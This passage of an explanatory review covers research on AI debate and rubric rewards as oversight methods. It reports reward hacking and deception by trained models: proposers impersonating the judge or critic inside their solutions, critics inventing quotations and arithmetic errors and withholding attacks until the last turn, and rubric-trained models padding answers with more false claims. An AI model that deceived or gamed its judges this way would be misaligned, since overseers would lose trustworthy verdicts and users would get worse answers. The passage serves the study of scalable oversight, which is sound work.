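The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were also instructed to win and to "use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". The debater defending the false claim had to argue from a false belief throughout, even if it knew the belief was false. In one debate, it had to assume that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges had to decide which claim was correct but, unlike judges in some later training experiments, were not told to ignore rhetoric.

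The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with the mistaken belief, which helps explain why those who read debates started out less accurate than chance. Debate raised their accuracy by 16 points. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, with 51.3% right before it and 48.8% after.

Although debate helped, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61.3% were right after reading it, compared with 74.0% of those in the group who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could give confident verdicts more weight in training, but this would reward advocates for making judges overconfident.

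AI judges had less room to improve through debate because they often answered correctly without it. GPT-5.2 still improved a little, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance, after it read the arguments.

In another test, the researchers told AI judges to hold a particular belief and answer from that perspective, but to revise their judgment if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Among judges with a mistaken belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers acknowledge that these two instructions may conflict. Some of the difference between the models may come from how each resolved that conflict rather than how well it followed the debate.

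### An opponent, checkable evidence and a capable judge

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their main results can't show why some audiences were helped and others misled. Some of the researchers also varied one condition at a time, which gives better evidence.

Arnesen and colleagues tested how much an opponent helps by showing the judge the trained models' arguments in four ways:

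| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, even though the consultants could not reply to each other. Verdicts were also as accurate after one round of debate, in which neither side could respond, as after two. Either the debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge made little use of their refutations.

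The opponent may matter more during training. A speech without evidence looks worse beside one that has some, which could explain why the debaters learned to quote more and the consultants did not. A rival alone is not enough, however. El and Zou's models also competed for the audience's choice, but the competing messages came from the same source and neither could include a rebuttal of false claims in the other.

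In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote checkable evidence, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and no arguments, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. El and Zou's shoppers also had little way to check what they were told.

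The human judges in the 2026 comparison improved without any source to consult, so evidence of this kind is not always necessary. But those debaters had not been trained against their judges, and such training might have taught them better ways to mislead.

Accuracy also depends on the judge's ability. Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three AI judges, and GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo however strong the debaters were. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also much less accurate when debates ran longer than two rounds, apparently because it could not keep track of the longer arguments.

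Prior knowledge also helps protect people from false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well language models could persuade people of true and false claims in conversation. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth, but unsure people found true and false claims equally persuasive. Confidence was not a reliable defense, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI model than when it was a person. These results are a problem for debate as an oversight method, which is meant to help judges with questions they cannot answer alone.

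## What do advocates learn when the judge is told to rule on correctness?

A developer can ask the judge whether an answer is correct, rather than which advocate is more convincing, and tell it to ignore rhetoric. In 2026, two teams trained proposers and critics using judges given roughly this task. Both teams used mathematics problems with known answers so they could check the verdicts. The proposers got better at mathematics in both experiments. The critics learned to attack, but many of their attacks had little to do with whether the answer was right.

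In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters had to defend assigned answers, so training could improve only their arguments. The proposers in the 2026 experiments wrote their own solutions, which training could improve along with their arguments.

### A judge that rules on the final answer

The problems in Kenton and colleagues' experiment resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

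The judge is told to rule for the proposer if its original final answer is correct and for the critic if it is not. It is also told to ignore persuasive language, and to examine the critique skeptically because the critic is told to find flaws even in a correct solution.

The judge must also rule a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without fully proving it, which fits poorly with these other rules. The judge decides what counts as advanced. The instruction includes a warning that proposers may cite results that do not exist, which is presumably the reason for the rule. But a solution with the right answer can still lose, so critics have a reason to complain about missing proofs.

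The proposer, by contrast, was told in its prompt that both the reasoning and the final answer were critical to the decision, and that an opponent would look for any error or omission, however subtle.

Kenton and colleagues compared training with a critic, training without one, and training on the known answers:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
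| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The gain is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that the peak was really higher with a critic, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

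The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. The proposer trained without a critic became less accurate even as its reward kept rising, while the one trained with a critic stayed close to its highest accuracy. On a task with no known answers, a developer could not see when accuracy peaked, so they would not know when to stop training. A method that keeps accuracy from falling is therefore more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

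Some of this stability may come from slower learning, which would delay judge hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the debate runs from becoming unstable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning would not obviously explain the higher peak, though.

### Measuring the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Like the macro-F1 score that Elasky and colleagues used, it exposes a judge that accepts nearly everything. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

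MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts.

The following invented figures show what judge hacking does to this measure. The proposer writes 100 solutions at each stage, of which 75 are correct:

| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
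|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.47 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.97 | 76% | 0.17 |

The proposer's reward has risen by almost a third, although the proposer is no better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy drops by only four points because it still accepts the correct solutions, but its MCC drops by nearly two-thirds because it has almost stopped distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

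In the experiment, MCC fell steadily when the proposer had no opponent. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The lone proposer learned to write in an authoritative tone, take mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. This may be because its prompt mentioned both a judge and an opponent.

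In one problem, a boss places nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. Including these cases brings the total to 704.

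After giving its wrong answer, the proposer wrote several paragraphs approving of it, partly posing as the critic and the judge. The real judge then repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

The judge also checked less as training went on, although its weights never changed. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Telling the judge to ignore persuasive language evidently did not protect it, but the researchers did not train a proposer without that instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

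These tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a proposer rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on unseen problems, while one rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. If so, checking that the reward stays high on new problems will not reveal judge hacking.

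### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, and it relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and these objections convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

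A critique worked well in one debate, where the problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer derived a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that the numbers could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that no positive numbers could. The judge confirmed this and correctly ruled against the proposer.

However, the judge tried at length to work out the true minimum and failed, then reached its verdict by reasoning that a solution with a flawed step must be incorrect. Although its instructions were to judge the final answer, it judged the soundness of the argument, so a proposer that reached the right number through a similar flaw might also have lost.

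Kenton and colleagues recognize that ruling on the final answer makes the judge's task harder. An answer can be right even if the reasoning for it is flawed, so the judge can be sure only by solving the problem on its own. Debate is supposed to spare a weak judge from doing that.

In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the case and rejected the accusation. The critics also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge find the solution catastrophically wrong.

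In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly do not care what the critic does as long as the proposer's first answer is good, since that answer is all they keep when they deploy the trained model. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt, and they accept that the critic may lie. But the critics fell short even of this standard, because much of what they wrote was a superficial attempt to impress the judge. Winning this way also gives a critic less incentive to look for the real error.

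To test whether a critic could learn to be more useful, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the known answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

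### Bluffing before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it had to depend more on the advocates.

The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Its valid criticisms were usually about copying mistakes. The judge was easily persuaded, even though it was still instructed to assess the critique skeptically.

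Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped when the judge was weakened. Both MCC and accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy almost reached the level seen with the standard judge and a critique. The proposer also learned to use capitals and accuse the critic, but its rebuttals still seem to have brought the judge back to the mathematical details. In preliminary tests, the standard judge gained nothing from the extra turn, perhaps because a critique alone had already kept it reliable.

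### Why critiques needed a word limit

The main results depend on limiting the length of critiques. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and deducted some reward for each word over the limit. In preliminary experiments without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost all problems, and the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The judge tended to believe longer critiques, so the critic could gain votes by adding words. The critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer had to write a solution that would survive whatever attack came.

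A dominant critic could harm the proposer by removing the difference in reward between correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution six of its eight votes and an incorrect one two. The correct solution earns 0.75 and the incorrect one 0.25, so training favors the correct one. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, both earn 0, and training no longer favors the correct one.

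A short limit can also lead the judge to accept a flawed solution, because the critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the advocates. They mention new rules in the judge's prompt as a possible alternative to word limits, but they have not shown that such rules would work.

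### Instructions that training overrode

Most debate runs used the "Honest Broker" prompt, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions. In one run, the prompt instead told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it could find no error, to tell the judge which part to examine most closely without suggesting that the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues found that critics trained under either prompt ended up making the same kinds of attacks and quibbles.

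This is what the reward would predict, because a critic gained nothing by confirming a correct answer, whatever its prompt said.

Kenton and colleagues then told some proposers to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first the proposers obeyed, though their solutions sometimes contained leaps in the argument or remarks that gave away their instructions. Later in training, they ignored the prompt and solved the problems correctly, reaching a peak accuracy similar to that of proposers with the ordinary prompt. The researchers suggest that it was easier to convince the judge with a correct solution than to hide a mistake.

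Misleading instructions had a more lasting effect on critics. Some critics were prompted to defend incorrect solutions and attack correct ones, lying if necessary. Before the weakened judge, these critics were still inventing arithmetic errors late in training. The judge believed them, so they were rewarded for lying as instructed. Defending an incorrect solution would only have lost them votes. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as when neither side had been told to mislead.

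An advocate therefore seems to keep following an instruction when training rewards it for doing so. The test was fairly mild, though, because a model that learned deceptive habits in earlier training might give them up less readily than one that was only prompted to deceive.

### Asking which of two solutions is better

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, instead of asking whether a single solution was correct. The preferred solution earned a reward of 1 and the other 0, and there was no critic. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for an incorrect one to fool the judge.

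The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and the proposer learned what those were more efficiently from direct comparisons. When both solutions are wrong, the judge still has to reward one, and when both are right, it has to choose based on some other quality.

This experiment comes close to comparing two judging instructions, but the change also affected how the reward was calculated and what the judge read. It was preliminary, and the researchers did not study in detail what the proposers wrote.

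They also tried making solutions easier to check by requiring short numbered steps. That proposer peaked lower, lost accuracy faster, and eventually hacked the judge more severely than the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules distracted the model from the mathematics.

### Critics that demanded a complete proof

Lennie Wells and colleagues trained advocates on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Both advocates were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The judge was the same model in some runs and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in others.

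In the shorter version of the debate, the critic responded to the solution and then the judge ruled. In the longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded again before the ruling, so the critic spoke last in both versions.

The critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. They repeatedly claimed that the solution was incomplete and did not meet the standard of a full proof. In the longer debates, a critic often agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

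The judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. When Llama judged the longer debates, agreement between the verdicts and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. Agreement also fell with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

It is unclear whether the critics got their standard of complete proof from the judge's instruction. Wells and colleagues describe the judge's task in one place as evaluating whether a solution is valid, and in another as evaluating its quality. Neither description mentions complete proofs, so the critics may have introduced the idea. But a judge asked about quality has more reason to take a complaint about an incomplete proof seriously than a judge asked about the final answer. The judge also chose among three verdicts. The researchers were unsure whether they had defined these well, and suggested that defining them differently might reduce the judge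 hacking.

The proposers kept improving despite the unfair verdicts. With the Llama judge, proposers trained through debate were more accurate than those trained without a critic, but less accurate than those trained on the known answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart.

A proposer can improve even when it usually loses, because training compares its attempts with each other. Wells and colleagues subtracted the average reward of eight attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts correct solutions 10% of the time and incorrect ones 2% of the time. If four of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is about 0.06. Correct attempts earn about 0.04 above this on average and incorrect ones about 0.04 below, so training still favors correct solutions. It stops favoring them only if the judge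 rejects both kinds equally often.

The researchers ran each method only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic. They present the results as early evidence, not proof, that debate works better.

### Where training starts and where it leads

Wells and colleagues distinguish between choices that set the starting point of training and choices that steer it. The advocates' prompts and initial weights set the starting point. The order of turns and the judge's criteria for picking a winner affect every reward, so they steer the advocates throughout training.

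They expect the effect of the starting point to fade in long training runs and the effect of the judging criteria to remain. Kenton and colleagues' honest critics fit this prediction, since they became indistinguishable from critics told to attack. The misleading critics show that a starting behavior can persist if the reward supports it.

The starting point can also matter if training could settle into either of two stable patterns, because the initial prompts might decide which one it reaches. For example, a critic that never makes an honest concession cannot learn whether conceding would be rewarded. Wells and colleagues offer the distinction as a loose way of thinking rather than a precise theory, and expect starting prompts to matter most in small experiments.

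For a developer, this suggests putting more effort into the judging criteria than into asking the advocates to be honest. But the criteria affect training only through how the judge applies them. In both experiments, critics gained from tactics that a judge concerned only with correctness would have ignored.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

The main differences between the two experiments are:

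| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The model had much to learn about both solving and critiquing | The model could already do most of the task before the researchers restricted it |
| Question for the judge | Is the final answer correct? | Is the solution valid, or of good quality? |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 500 words |
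| Judge's reliability with a critic | Stable for much of training | Fell as the judge rejected correct solutions |
| Proposer's accuracy with a critic | Rose, then held steady | Rose throughout |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the first row. They say Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered the MATH problems, both as a proposer and as a judge, which is probably why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that can already spot most errors has little left to learn except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticize solutions.

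Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no reason to be honest, and spoke last. They suggest penalizing a critic when the proposer shows that its objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They are unsure these fixes would be enough, because critics might find subtler tactics.

But the critics in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had the same incentive and also spoke last, so these rules alone cannot explain the difference. The word limit may explain more of it. Without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critics also overwhelmed the judge, on harder problems and with a model that had plenty left to learn, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems was not the whole explanation either. The wording of the judge's question might have contributed, but too much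 else differed between the experiments to tell how much.

### Choosing the best critique without training

It is also unclear whether critics need training. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting among many critiques from a model with fixed weights.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then gave the probability that the solution was correct. If J(a, c) is that probability for solution a after critique c, the ideal proposer chooses the solution with the highest value of

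min over c of J(a, c).

The chosen solution is the one that does best against its most damaging critique. The researchers approximated this by choosing the best of up to 20 solutions and the most damaging of up to 10 critiques. This "best-of-N" selection imitates the pressure of training and lets the researchers vary the strength of each side separately.

The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The judge was told to rule only on correctness. For programs, the judge had to answer in one word whether the code would pass all hidden tests. The critic's prompt forbade it to concede.

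When the researchers chose programs only for their appeal to the judge, the win rate rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic reversed this, even when they picked its critiques at random. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead made almost no measurable difference. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

When the researchers gave the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in, debate still did better on programming and puzzles, so the length of the critic's text does not fully explain why it helped on those tasks. On the proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

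Choosing stronger critiques did help on some individual questions, especially when the critic could find an input on which a program failed. One program used a made-up formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree. In a small case with two branches, the formula gives 6. In a losing critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no mistake. In a winning critique, the critic calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's confidence in the program fell from 59% to zero.

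The value 4 is also wrong, though Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The first step reaches the end of one branch, and crossing from there to the end of the other takes four more steps on average, so the correct value is 5. The judge was right to reject the program, which was wrong, but did so because of a false calculation. Rewarding the critic for this verdict would not teach it that its arithmetic was mistaken.

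The finding about critic selection seems to conflict with preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which training a proposer against a fixed critic worked no better than training it without one. They concluded that the two should learn together. Both results could be right, because a proposer in training can find a weakness in the critic on one question and exploit it on the next, while best-of-N selection starts afresh with each question.

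Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics may start to matter only after the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary critic. The test used few questions, and its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit. Its critics also could not reason privately. They sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

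## Does a detailed rubric leave less room for exploitation?

A judge asked whether a solution is valid or good has a lot of freedom to decide what counts. A developer could reduce that freedom with a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. The judge then makes many small decisions instead of one large one, and the developer can see which of them produced the reward.

Most studies of rubrics as rewards train a single model to answer questions, with no opponent. Applying their findings to debate therefore requires inference, although a proposer rewarded on a rubric would have similar incentives.

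### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion k in a rubric has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. An AI judge decides whether the criterion describes the answer (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = (Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights) / Σ |wₖ|.

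An answer earns the absolute weight of each desirable feature it has and each undesirable feature it avoids. Dividing by the total absolute weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric assigns weights of 5 to recommending emergency care, 3 to explaining why, and −2 to suggesting a harmful drug. An answer that recommends emergency care without explaining why and doesn't suggest the drug earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

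Rubrics can work better than vaguer instructions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell a good answer from a deliberately worsened one, and small judges improved the most.

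Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model that had only learned to satisfy checklists could do well on it. But Gunjal and colleagues also found a smaller gain, up to 7%, on multiple-choice science questions, where satisfying a checklist doesn't raise the score.

### Credit that better judges would refuse

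Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each domain, one training run used a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) and another used a strong judge (gpt-oss-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts did not affect training.

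Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the panel thought the answers did not meet. This share could rise partly because a model runs out of real improvements while the judge keeps making random mistakes. But the panel's scores also stopped improving, rising from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training and then slipping to 0.36, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its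 gain after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The panel also makes mistakes, and its members scored only about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1 in a test against medical and science experts, three to seven points above the weak judge. The answers in that test came from models that had not trained against these judges. A judge that looks only slightly worse on ordinary answers may therefore be much worse once a model has learned to exploit its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, although two larger models showed a similar rise in rejected credit.

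In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with another model and the same weak judge. The weak judge's score for medical answers climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. They point out that generic criteria are easy to exploit because the same criteria recur across questions. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" regardless of what the summary contains.

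These experiments could not isolate one weakness in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did so by creating a weakness themselves. They added a bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers, so a model may most quickly find the weaknesses that are hardest to distinguish from quality.

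### Three grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases of credit that the panel rejected. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. One of their rubric items can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution, or thinner blood. The answers in the last column are invented:

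| Judge's error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly receives credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cell mass, but not that this thins the blood |
| Infers something the answer does not state | 34.6% | Says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, so the judge assumes the writer had hemodilution in mind |
| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | Says that pregnancy affects the blood |

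The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The judging instruction prohibited the first kind by telling judges to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing but, as in the earlier tests of AI judges, they did not always follow the instruction.

All three errors make it easier to earn credit with vague coverage than with precise statements. A model that mentions twenty relevant topics but makes none of the twenty specific claims in the rubric can still get credit for some of them.

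### When the judge applies the rubric well

A better judge reduces these errors, but it cannot penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of them when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without the rubrics.

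Without rubrics, the panel gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics probably explain much of this. Presence-based criteria, which an answer satisfies by mentioning something, whatever the quality of the rest, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria against errors and other unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria against unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 26% to 60%.

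This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, and they contained more false claims. Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims of every kind, but not a higher proportion of false ones. The rubric therefore seems to have led the model to make more claims rather than less accurate ones. This explanation rests on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training a model on a more balanced rubric.

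The judges without rubrics also had an instruction to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The comparison was therefore partly between two judging instructions, and theirs favored the untrained model's style. By the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, the trained model had improved from 21 points out of 100 to 32.

### How large must a penalty be?

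An invented example shows why a penalty for false statements may not be enough. A rubric has four presence-based items, each with a weight of 2. A short, accurate answer satisfies two of them. A long answer satisfies all four but contains a false statement. The developer then adds a penalty for containing a false statement:

| Weight of the penalty | Short, accurate answer | Long answer with a false statement |
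|---|---|---|
| None | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1 |
| 2 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| 4 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| 6 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 |

If the penalty has weight p, the accurate answer wins when

(4 + p) / (8 + p) > 8 / (8 + p),

so p must exceed 4, the combined weight of the two extra items in the long answer. If the long answer covered ten extra items, the penalty would have to exceed 20. Adding more detail to a rubric can therefore make an existing penalty too small.

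A penalty of 2 narrows the gap between the answers' rewards from 0.5 to 0.2, but this may not weaken the incentive. Mahmoud and colleagues' training procedure subtracts the average reward, then divides by the spread. If half of the model's attempts were like the short answer and half like the long one, the results would be −1 and +1 whether the gap was 0.5 or 0.2, so training would favor the long answer just as strongly as before.

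The penalty must be larger still if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge notices the false statement with probability d and wrongly finds one in the accurate answer with probability f. The accurate answer then has the higher average reward only if

p(d − f) > 4.

If d is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 10, which is more than the other four items are worth combined. Such mistakes are likely, because a judge can check whether an answer mentions something by reading it, but has to know the subject to recognize a false statement. The penalty also applies only once, so a second false statement adds no further penalty.

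### Criteria that compensate for one another

In the example, the extra items make up for the false statement because the judge scores each criterion separately and the reward adds up the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) identifies this compensation between criteria as the main weakness of such rewards.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of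 the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The incentive existed before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming another relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by replacing the most important advice with the name of one more relevant item.

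Their remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups and credits a group only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. If qᵢ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 when it does not, the score of a group with n criteria is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria earns credit only when an answer meets all three, and the answer meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Meeting the last criterion gains the group's whole weight if the other two are met and nothing otherwise, so it gains a quarter of that weight on average. If the criteria were scored separately, meeting it would always gain one third.

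In the invented example, the four items could form two pairs. The short answer would complete one pair and the long answer would complete both. If the false statement cancels one of the long answer's pairs, each answer earns 0.5, so the padding no longer raises the score. Putting all four items in one group would be too strict. The short answer would earn nothing because it is incomplete, and the long one would earn nothing because of the false statement, so comparing them would provide no training signal. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, every reward was identical within about two-thirds of the sets of attempts at the same question.

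The study compared several other changes, each over three training runs:

| How the rubric became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same, with an added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
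| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
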